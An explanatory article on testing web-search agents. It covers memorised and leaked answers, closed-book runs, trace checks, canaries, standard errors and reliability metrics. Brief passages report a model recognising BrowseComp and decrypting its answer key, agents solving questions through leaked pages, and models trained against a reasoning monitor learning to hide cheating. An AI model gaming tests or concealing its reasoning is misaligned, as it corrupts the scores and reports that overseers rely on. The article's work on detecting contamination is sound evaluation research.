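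A run that skips a search hasn't necessarily gone wrong. Song and colleagues give extra credit to an agent that searches for part of the chain and correctly fills in the rest from memory. A user may not mind either, but an agent that guessed correctly this time may guess wrong on the next question.

A tester can estimate how many passes are unsound by reading a random sample of them. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 3 of 20 sampled passes rest on a wrong figure or an invented fact. That suggests about 10 of the 70 are unsound. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 38%, so a tester who wants to publish the estimate should read more passes.

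### Does the written reasoning explain the choice?

Reading a trace is less useful if the agent's notes don't reflect what drove its choices. The mismatch is visible in one TRAIL trace, where the agent wrote that it would call its search agent but its code only printed the task. Other mismatches may leave no sign. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide evidence of cheating.

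The objection is a good reason to give more weight to tool calls and results than to the agent's account of them. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in runs by a personal assistant and had a judge look for them. When the judge saw only the assistant's final response, it flagged 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones, which is worse than chance. With the full trace, it flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 13% of the clean ones.

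Tool inputs can also reveal what the agent's notes leave out. In the 2023 run, a query included the surname "Carew", which showed that the agent had drawn on its memory.

A tester can check a suspected cause by changing it. In the Gemini 8 run, the note "72 hours" seems to come from the search result about a three-day flight. The tester can edit the saved result to say four days and let the agent continue from there. If the calculator then receives 96, the agent was using the search result. If it still receives 72, the figure probably came from memory. This works even when a company hides its model's reasoning, because the tester only changes what a tool returned.

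## Checking that the answer was found and not remembered or leaked

An agent can get a question right without doing the search that the question was meant to require. Take the question about the first spaceflight to dock with another craft and its commander's next flight. A model may remember how long both flights lasted and only have to divide one by the other. It may suspect that the flights are Gemini 8 and Apollo 11 and search for them by name to confirm it. Or it may open a page that reprints the question with its answer, 18.3. Scoring only the final answer gives all three runs the same mark as a run that worked through the clues.

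The reprinted question is an example of contamination, in which a test's questions or answers reach the model through its training data or through pages it finds during the test. A model can also remember or guess an answer without contamination, because its training data covers much of the web and includes a lot about spaceflight.

### Running the questions without tools

The easiest check is a closed-book run, in which the same model answers the same questions without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports such runs for six models on four existing tests. A question counted as solved if any of the model's four attempts was right, a measure called pass@4. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions this way, and the average across all models and tests was 38.9%. A single attempt would have given lower figures, so a tester should allow as many attempts without tools as with them.

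With tools, MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5 points on BrowseComp, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 from a score of 20.4% without them. *REDSearcher* (2026), which describes a search agent, argues that this gain measures search ability better than the final score does. The gain favors models that know less, because they have more questions left to gain, and the paper's own agent had the lowest score without tools of the systems compared. Of the questions it couldn't solve without tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved about 51% with them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 62%, assuming that both still solved every question they could solve without tools. That is a gap of 11 points, compared with 21 between their gains.

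Closed-book runs can also help in choosing a model. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) uses one model to write answers from evidence that a separate search agent has collected. Without any evidence, a DeepSeek model got 36.65% of 3,869 questions right and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%. The paper uses Qwen3-32B because its score would depend more on the evidence.

When a model answers a question correctly closed-book, we can't tell whether it saw the question in training or just knows the subject. Even if it answers incorrectly, memory may still help it when it can search, because it may know enough to guess where to look.

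### Guessing first and searching afterwards

*LiveBrowseComp* looked for such guesses in traces from BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed collection of documents. It checked whether each query's key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning or in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

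Some of these queries come from a reasonable search method rather than a guess at the answer. For example, an agent that went through the Gemini flights one by one would also take names from memory.

In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) more narrowly measure whether the model writes the right answer before any retrieved page contains it. They ran a DeepSeek model on questions from several public training sets for search agents. On one of them, OpenSeeker, successful runs averaged 50 retrieval calls, but the right answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds. In 20% of the successful runs, the model wrote the answer before any retrieved page contained it. A long trace is therefore weak evidence of a long search, because the model may have spent much of it checking the answer.

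For questions with arithmetic, the tester should apply this measure to the facts behind the calculation, such as the name of the second flight, because otherwise every correct run would look like a guess.

*LiveBrowseComp* describes a harsher test, which deletes every document that supports the right answers from the BrowseComp-Plus collection but leaves the search tool working. The six models solved an average of 6.2% of the questions in this test, compared with 26.1% without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with search. The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and argues that a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer when it found no support. But many users would want an agent to drop an answer that it can't confirm. The scores also don't distinguish agents that gave up from agents that accepted a wrong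 answer from the remaining documents.

Other evidence suggests that finding the right document matters a great deal. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and compared them on 366 questions for which some but not all of the agents retrieved a document sufficient for the answer. Agents were right 73.8% of the time when they retrieved such a document and 2.2% of the time when they didn't.

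That 2.2% seems hard to reconcile with closed-book scores above 20%, especially as three of the models appear in both studies. The most likely explanation is that an agent that suspects the answer searches for it by name and retrieves the document, so its remembered answers count among the 73.8%. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their comparison can't separate skill at writing queries from the use of prior knowledge in them.

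### Questions newer than the training data

A model can't remember an event that happened after its training. EvoBrowseComp and LiveSearch use recent facts for this reason among others, and *LiveBrowseComp* was designed around it. Its 335 questions each depend on something published in the 90 days before the team built the set. The procedure was:

1. Collect dated events from six public databases, which cover news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes.
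2. Drop events whose main facts were available earlier, events that received wide coverage, and events whose answers might still change, such as a film's box-office total.
3. Have a trained writer build a question with several steps around each remaining event. The answer must be short, and mustn't appear in the first three pages of search results for the question.
4. Have other people check the evidence and look for a second valid answer, with language models suggesting candidates.
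5. Give the question to three more people, and delete it if any of them solves it within 30 minutes.
6. Look for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and delete the question if they make all the recent ones unnecessary.

The recent fact in a question may be only a clue, and the answer may be older. One question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 but asks for the year of a similar flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. Another asks which product a new vulnerability affects, but its other clues describe the product's name and its Canadian developer. A model that knew the company could perhaps name the product without reading about the vulnerability. Correct guesses of this kind must be rare, since every model tested scored below 2% without tools.

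Scores with search were also much lower than on BrowseComp. The table shows six of the 11 models, with each score averaged over four runs.

| Model | BrowseComp | Recent questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
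| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

Across all 11 models, the drop ranged from 13.8 to 35.8 points, less than the 25 to 40 points given in the paper's abstract. GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh, and DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth. The team reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two sets and concludes that rankings on older tests no longer reliably predict performance. That conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek v3.2. The published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.77 for all 11 models, but 0.92 without it.

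To check whether the new questions were harder, the team asked people who hadn't written any of the questions to try both sets using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. The team therefore attributes the agents' lower scores on the new questions to no longer being able to rely on remembered answers.

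This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people. Agents may still have had more trouble with the new questions for another reason, such as recent and obscure pages that their search service hadn't indexed or their page reader couldn't open. The sizes of the drops hint at some such cause. MiniMax M2.5 had solved nearly twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions without tools as GLM 5.1, so it should have lost much more than GLM 5.1 if memory were the whole explanation, but it lost slightly less.

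New questions also tend to contain dates, which prompt a model to search, as the direct questions about the mayor of Paris did. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast on questions meant to lie outside their knowledge. The models searched on 98% to 99% of the questions with a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but on only 77% to 82% of those without one.

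The protection also wears off as later models are trained on text about the events, and the questions are already on Hugging Face, where an agent could find them.

### When the test itself is on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents come across a test this way. They logged the sources that three Perplexity search agents retrieved while answering established tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, each agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face on about 3.4% of the questions. The team then blocked Hugging Face and reran those same questions, so that differences in difficulty wouldn't affect the comparison. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the leaks would have added only about half a point to the score on the whole exam.

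*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the problem much more often. It covers six medical tests, some of which reuse exam questions that study websites have reprinted for years. The agent was Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for web research.

| Test | Questions | Agent retrieved the question with its answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) |
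| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 149 | 3 (2.0%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) |

Wang and colleagues also counted two milder kinds of leak: search results that included a URL pointing to a test or an exam site, and pages that contained the wording of the question but not the answer. Neither consistently helped the agent, but finding the answer did. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was right 19% of the time on the turn when it retrieved a leaked answer and 79% of the time on the next turn. The first figure is low partly because turns with no working answer counted as wrong.

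Leaked answers had a smaller effect on total scores. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect at up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam, which looks too high. The agent scored 24.8% on the whole set and 20.8% on the questions whose search results never pointed to a test or exam site. The 4% seems to be the difference between these scores, but the questions in the second group may have been harder. Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so leaked answers can't have added more than about two points. On MedMCQA, leaving out the 507 leaked questions lowers the score from 87% to about 85%.

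Leaked answers barely raise an agent's score if it can already answer the questions without search. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

### Blocking pages and correcting the score

A tester can block the pages that reprint a test, then rerun the affected questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one such correction. The model had scored 86.81% on the 1,266 BrowseComp questions, in a set-up where one agent hands out work to others. An improved check then flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran them. The model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell to 86.57%.

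Marking all 11 wrong without a rerun would have given a score of 85.94%, which is unfair to an agent that could solve eight of them properly. Anthropic used this stricter method on the best single-agent run, where marking three newly flagged solutions wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

The same number of leaks can lower another model's score more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reports 11 flagged problems in the multi-agent run, but only five were still correct after the rerun, which lowered the score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

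Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and obtained the answer key, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

A block list covers only the sites someone thought to include. Han and colleagues found that limiting searches to pages from before a test's release also lowered scores on two of their three tests, which suggests that later pages on other sites contained leaked answers. But some of those later pages may have been legitimate sources, and the date filter could miss pages with no recorded date.

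What counts as a leak can also be unclear. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78%. But finding the article behind a question may be what a search agent should do. When testing search, the tester should block pages that reprint the question with its answer but leave the original source available.

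### Private questions and searches of the trace

If the questions and answers stay private, the agent has no copy to find. Restricting downloads protects them less, because anyone with access can upload a public copy, as Han and colleagues point out. However, outsiders can't check a private answer key for mistakes. The questions also aren't entirely private, since each run sends them to the company that serves the model and sends parts of them to the search service. A model may also know the answer to an unpublished question.

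The remaining check is to search the saved traces for the test's name, the address of its download page and long stretches of the question's wording. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a similar check on an agent that writes simulations in code. The team looked for any ten consecutive words that appeared in both the retrieved text and the reference solution, and found none in 50 tasks. This works for long solutions, but a short answer such as 18.3 appears on many unrelated pages, so the tester has to match the question instead.

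Test makers can make leaks easier to detect by adding a canary, a random string that an honest agent has no reason to see. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends putting canaries in every source that might let an agent cheat. If a canary appears in a trace, the agent has probably reached a copy of the test, but this check misses copies that lack the string.

Reprints on exam sites often leave out the test's name as well. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model read the retrieved pages and decide whether they gave the answer away. On Medbullets, the model caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. Anthropic's first check also missed cases, so the number of leaks found is best treated as a minimum. This check is impossible when companies hide their agents' traces, because testers see only the final report and the addresses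 of the pages visited.

### Is it a fault to use what the model knows?

Developers of search agents can fairly argue that prior knowledge is part of searching well. A person who suspects the answer and confirms it in two minutes is a better researcher than one who needs an hour. As long as the agent checks its guess against a good source, the answer is as reliable as one it found without a guess.

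The score may be a poor forecast of how an agent will do on other questions if much of it comes from good guesses. People also ask about last week's prices or a small local supplier, where the model has nothing useful to remember, and the agent may do far worse. Counting leaked answers is harder to defend, because a user's own question rarely has a published answer key.

The check a tester needs depends on what claim the score is meant to support. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 questions right, but in four of those 70 runs it opened a page with the test's answers. The tester blocks the page and reruns those four questions, and the agent gets three right, which lowers its score to 69. Without tools, the model gets 25 questions right, including 22 of those 69. The tester also writes 40 questions about events after the model's training, and the agent gets 18 right.

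| Claim about the agent | Check that protects it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It answers these questions without copying from the test | Trace search, then a rerun with the leaked page blocked | 69 of 100 |
| It answers questions that the model can't answer alone | Closed-book run | 47 of 75 |
| It found the key fact before naming it | Comparing the model's text with the search results | 37 of those 47 |
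| It can handle facts too new to remember | Questions newer than the training data | 18 of 40 |

Keeping the questions private protects the first claim in advance. The figure of 37 comes from reading the traces of the 47 runs and excluding the ten in which the agent stated the key fact before it appeared in any search result. The answers in those ten runs are still correct, and they count against the agent only if someone claims that it discovered them.

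A company choosing a general assistant can reasonably go by the 69%, but the 45% on recent events matters more if it needs an agent to look up new prices. The developer also has reason to compare the runs, because the model alone correctly answered three questions that the agent got wrong with search. The agent's traces on those questions may show what led it away from the right answer.

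## Repeating runs and reading the score

An agent that gets 69 of 100 questions right might have got 65 or 73 on another hundred just as hard, and it might get 71 on a second try at the same ones. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation. When each answer counts as simply right or wrong, the formula is:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions)

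On GAIA's 165 public questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of 3.4 points. Two standard errors on either side of a score give a rough 95% range, so the agent's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 82%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The standard error accounts only for chance, so a longer test doesn't remove errors caused by the judge, the harness or leaked answers.

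### The BrowseComp scores of 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,266 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 1.1 points here. The gap between first and third place is also 1.1 points, or 14 questions, and two equally good agents would often differ by that much by chance.

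The table also includes scores from R&D World (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, and from Steel.dev's October 2026 list of published results.

| System | BrowseComp score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents in parallel | 92.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 0.8 |
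| GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent | 90.4% | 0.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0% | 0.9 |

Claude Mythos 5 gained 5.3 points from working as several agents, which is too large a gain to plausibly be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 1.8 points, and it is less certain that this gain is real. Steel.dev ranks GPT-5.6 Sol's four-agent score first because it lists Claude Mythos 5 by its single-agent score, so the leader depends on which set-up is counted. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% when the harness condensed its earlier work and 90.4% when the harness kept all of it, a difference of about ten questions that could easily be chance.

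OpenAI's table also gives each model's highest score across all effort settings. If several settings were equally good, the highest score would usually come from the luckiest run. This upward bias is small if more effort reliably helps, but a buyer who uses a cheaper setting shouldn't expect to get the published score.

A reader with the results for each question could compare two models more precisely by looking only at the questions they disagree on. Suppose one model leads by 14 questions. If the two disagree on just 30 questions, splitting them 22 to 8, the lead is about 2.6 standard errors and probably real. If they disagree on 100, splitting them 57 to 43, the same lead is only 1.4 standard errors. A launch table with one score per model doesn't show how many questions the models disagree on, so readers can't tell whether a lead is strong or weak evidence.

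Some results are published with error estimates. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, scored Claude Opus 5 at 89.0% on BrowseComp in August 2026, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%. The width of that range suggests that OpenRouter used fewer than half of the BrowseComp questions. The range includes the 90.8% in OpenAI's table, so the two results don't conflict. The software company Vellum reports that Anthropic has published standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Opus 5 on that test, by 52.6% to 29.0%, but Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 22.4%, could be due to chance.

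### Two agents with the same accuracy

Repeating the runs shows whether an agent solves the same questions each time. One agent might always solve the same 60% of the questions and fail the rest, while another has a 60% chance of solving each question on every attempt. Both would score about 60% on a single run, but their results on each question over five runs would tell them apart.

| | Same 60% every time | 60% chance on every question |
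|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 60% | 99% |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

If the agent solves a question with probability p, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The test's score on either measure is the average over its questions. Pass@k matters to a person who can recognise a right answer and try again, while pass^k matters to someone who asks once a day and acts on every answer.

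Applying these formulas to the average accuracy of the whole test is a common mistake. It works for the second agent, whose chance is the same on every question, but for the first agent it predicts a pass^5 of 8% when the true value is 60%. The error is also large for OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what software does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. With a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. Its failures must therefore be concentrated on tasks it can hardly ever solve.

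Raising an observed success rate to a power also gives a slightly wrong answer for a single question. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and the tester wants pass^3. Of the 120 possible sets of three runs, 35 contain only successes, which gives 29%. Cubing 0.7 gives 34%, which is too high because it can count the same successful run more than once. Only one of the 120 sets contains three failures, so pass@3 is 99%.

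Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over the questions, where p is the share of a question's runs that succeed. A question contributes 1 when all its runs have the same outcome and 0 when half succeed and half fail. With five runs, it contributes 0.36 if one run differs from the rest and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Consistency measured from only a few runs tends to be too high, because even a fair coin sometimes lands the same way five times. The second agent's true outcome consistency is 0.04, but five runs per question would give about 0.23 on average. Uncorrected figures for two agents are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. A simple correction for k runs is to multiply the measured value by k, subtract 1 and divide by k − 1, which turns 0.23 back into about 0.04.

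### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these and other properties for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 public questions and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 that an earlier audit had found faulty. The approach comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers certify a system by how consistently it behaves and how badly it fails, as well as how often it works.

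The team ran every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it. At that setting, differences between runs come from sources other than random sampling, such as tiny rounding differences in the computers that serve the model. GAIA runs also use the live web, so changing search results may explain some of their variation.

The team then changed the conditions in several ways:

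- **Reworded prompts.** GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by the original accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
- **Tool faults.** The harness made a fifth of the tool calls fail at first, mostly with timeouts, server errors or messages about too many requests.
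- **Changed formats.** Dates, field names and the layout of tool results changed, but their meaning stayed the same.
- **Stated confidence.** After finishing, the agent saw its whole run again and rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

Two of these tests are weaker than they sound. In the published pseudocode, the harness retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent. The first retry has a 30% chance of succeeding, the second 50% and the third 70%, so the agent receives an error on only about 2% of tool calls. This may partly explain why 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy on GAIA.

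The rewording can also make a question easier. One example is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version includes the names France and Paris, so the agent only has to search for the population. If many of the rewritten questions contain such hints, the scores understate how sensitive the agents are to wording.

Rewording the questions affected the agents more than faults did. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to run a different search, whereas a customer-service task allows only a few sensible actions. This is a practical weakness because users rarely phrase a question the way a test does.

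The overall reliability score is the average of three parts. Consistency combines the outcomes, the sequence of actions, and the time and money spent. Robustness combines the results from runs with faults, changed formats and reworded prompts. Predictability is based on the agent's stated confidence. The team also checked for harmful or forbidden actions but kept those results separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

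### What happened on GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and reliability barely rose on GAIA. Their GAIA dashboard, *Benchmark*, gives the individual figures, five of which are below. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches actual success rates. The next column gives the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

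| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Separates right from wrong | Prompt robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Most reliable overall | 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Most accurate | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

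GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent. Its average consistency was 0.60, and since even a question with the most evenly split results scores 0.04, GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on at least two questions in five. It was more consistent on the airline tasks, where *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an outcome consistency of 0.83.

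The least accurate agent has the same outcome consistency as the most accurate one because it fails so consistently. An agent with 12.9% accuracy can't score below 0.55 on this measure, however erratic it is, since a low average leaves little room for variation. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this is only partly true, and outcome consistency is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

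The claim that reliability "barely rose" also depends on the scale. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, more accurate agents tend to be more reliable overall (correlation 0.76), but reliability rises by only about 0.02 for every 10 points of accuracy. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score and was already near its maximum for most agents, which limits how far the score can rise. The separate figures for consistency and confidence are stronger evidence of slow progress than the overall score.

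Rabanser and colleagues' *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* says that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, the predecessor is presumably GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort, because the version of GPT-5.2 in the table has an overall reliability of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.5. Most of that gain came from robustness. When tools failed, GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its accuracy, by far the worst of the 15 results, while GPT-5.5 kept all of it.

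The team also found that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. On harder GAIA questions, some models became more consistent because they failed every time, while others became less consistent.

Older figures from this project may use a different formula for consistency. The first version of the paper gave every question with mixed results a consistency of zero, even if four of the five runs agreed. Its averages are therefore the share of questions on which all the runs agreed, which is useful but lower than the corrected figure. The final version also blocks three ways agents could reach the GAIA answers.

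The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers two tests with one harness each, so results could differ with another harness, and it includes only 26 airline tasks. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look steadier than they would be at the most accurate setting. The choice and weighting of the measures are also matters of judgment.

### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

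Stated confidence can help a user decide which answers to check only if the agent is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Even a perfectly calibrated agent may not meet this condition. For example, if an agent is right 79% of the time and always states 79% confidence, its stated confidence doesn't help the user choose which answers to check.

On GAIA, newer models were better calibrated but no better at separating right from wrong answers. The most accurate of the 15 agents was the worst at separating them, with a score of 0.57. Rabanser and colleagues' predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most accurate agent scored 0.80 on this measure, lower than the 0.84 it would have got by stating 79% every time. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.80, but this was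 higher than the 0.77 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from errors in the answer key. When an agent is right but the key is wrong, the agent's high confidence counts against it. Predictability improved for almost every agent on τ-bench when the team left out the faulty tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents to rate their own confidence because most users of commercial models have no other way to measure it. The alternatives they mention, such as a second model that reads the whole run or a predictor trained on past runs, cost more or require data that most users lack. A user can also ask the same question twice and compare the answers. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because an agent that confuses Lipa's former boyfriend with the current one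 may do so every time.

### Why five good steps can make a poor answer

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all the steps of a five-step question right 77% of the time (0.95^5). With 20 steps, the figure falls to 36%.

Independence means that an error on one step makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. This assumption often fails because some questions are harder than others at every step. On 100 questions with five steps each, an agent with an error rate of 5% per step makes 25 errors. If no question has more than one error, the agent scores 75%. If the errors all fall on the same five questions, it scores 95%. The 77% from the simple formula is close to the bottom of this range.

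Agents can also recover from errors. One that gets an empty search result can try another query, and one that computes an absurd flight time can recheck its units. If the agent in the example caught and fixed half of its errors, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the whole run 88% of the time, still assuming independence.

In other runs, the first error causes the later ones. The agent that mistook Czech crowns for Swedish ones then searched for the wrong exchange rate and divided by it. Counting these as three errors when calculating a success rate per step would underestimate the agent, which carried out the last two steps properly given the first mistake. The calculation should use how often a step succeeds when the earlier ones were right.

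The simple formula is therefore useful as a warning but poor as a forecast. Longer questions can even be easier, as the branching puzzles in *The Amazing Agent Race* were. A tester who wants to know how an agent handles long questions should include questions of several lengths and report the accuracy for each length.

### Two objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that testers should not work on accuracy alone. An agent that is always right is also consistent, but they say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers replace tests with harder ones as scores rise.

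The objection is somewhat stronger for the top agents on BrowseComp. An agent with 91.5% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.69. But its pass^5 could be anywhere from about 58% to 91.5%, depending on whether it fails on different questions each time or always on the same ones. A company that wants the same figure every morning would find an agent at 58% very different from one at 91.5%. Higher accuracy also doesn't show a user which answers are wrong, and on GAIA the most accurate agent was the worst at indicating this.

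The other objection is that consistency isn't always good. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and an agent that can take several paths may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out measures of path similarity when variety is useful.

For factual questions, the objection applies only to the path, not the answer. Someone who asks how long Apollo 11 lasted doesn't need the agent to send the same queries in the same order each time. Leaving out the path measures would change the consistency scores on the GAIA dashboard by less than 0.07 and overall reliability by about 0.02 at most. An auditor who has to retrace each run may still want the path measures.

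Variation between runs can also help if the answers are combined. Steel.dev lists two GAIA scores for OpenAI's Deep Research, 67.36% from single runs and 72.57% from combining 64 runs by consensus. Consensus helps when the wrong answers differ from run to run and the right one recurs, but not when the agent makes the same mistake every time.

### More questions or more runs?

Repeating runs is expensive. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's own summary of an earlier version with 14 models, reports 500 full benchmark runs. Individual GAIA runs have cost nearly $3,000, according to TinyFish's company newsletter *what a benchmark score actually contains*. That is about $18 per question, and five such runs would cost nearly $15,000.

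If the aim is to estimate accuracy, new questions are a better use of the money than repeated ones. The variance of a score has two sources, differences between questions and differences between runs on the same question. Repeating runs reduces only the second, while adding questions reduces both. GPT-5.5's accuracy and consistency on GAIA imply that slightly more than half of the variance in a single-run score came from differences between runs. For an agent like that, a tester who can afford 500 runs could expect these standard errors:

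| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 questions, one run each | 2.2 points |
| 250 questions, two runs each | 2.6 points |
| 100 questions, five runs each | 3.7 points |

But the first design doesn't measure consistency, and good questions take a lot of work to write. When the question set is fixed, as with GAIA, repeating the runs is the only way to reduce the error further. Five runs instead of one would cut GPT-5.5's standard error on the 165 questions from 3.8 points to 2.8. A reasonable compromise for a large set is to run every question once and a random sample of about 50 five times, which gives a precise estimate of accuracy and a rough idea of consistency.

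### Cost per correct answer

Dividing the total cost of a test by the number of correct answers makes it possible to compare a cheap, weak agent with an expensive, strong one. In the Princeton leaderboard's general-purpose harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 106 GAIA questions correctly for $122, or $1.15 per correct answer. DeepSeek V3 answered 60 correctly for $5, or about 8 cents each.

DeepSeek V3 looks best on this measure, which leaves out the cost of wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 46 more correct answers for an extra $117, or $2.54 each. If a wrong answer costs more than $2.54, for instance because someone spends ten minutes finding the mistake, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the better buy.

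The price also depends on the harness. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers, the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists 77.78% for $87.16 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.22% for $168.99 with another harness. These percentages fit 35 and 19 correct answers out of 45, so each correct answer cost $2.49 with Claude Code and $8.89 with the other harness.

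An agent's consistency affects the cost per correct answer when a user can check answers and retry. Suppose the two agents with 60% accuracy cost $1 per run, and the user allows up to five attempts at each question. The agent that always fails the same questions uses all five attempts on 40% of them, so it costs an average of $2.60 per question, or $4.33 per correct answer. The agent with a 60% chance of success on every attempt solves 99% of the questions at an average of $1.65 each, or $1.67 per correct answer. If the user can't tell whether an answer is right and stops after one run, both agents cost $1.67 per correct answer, and 40% of their answers are wrong.
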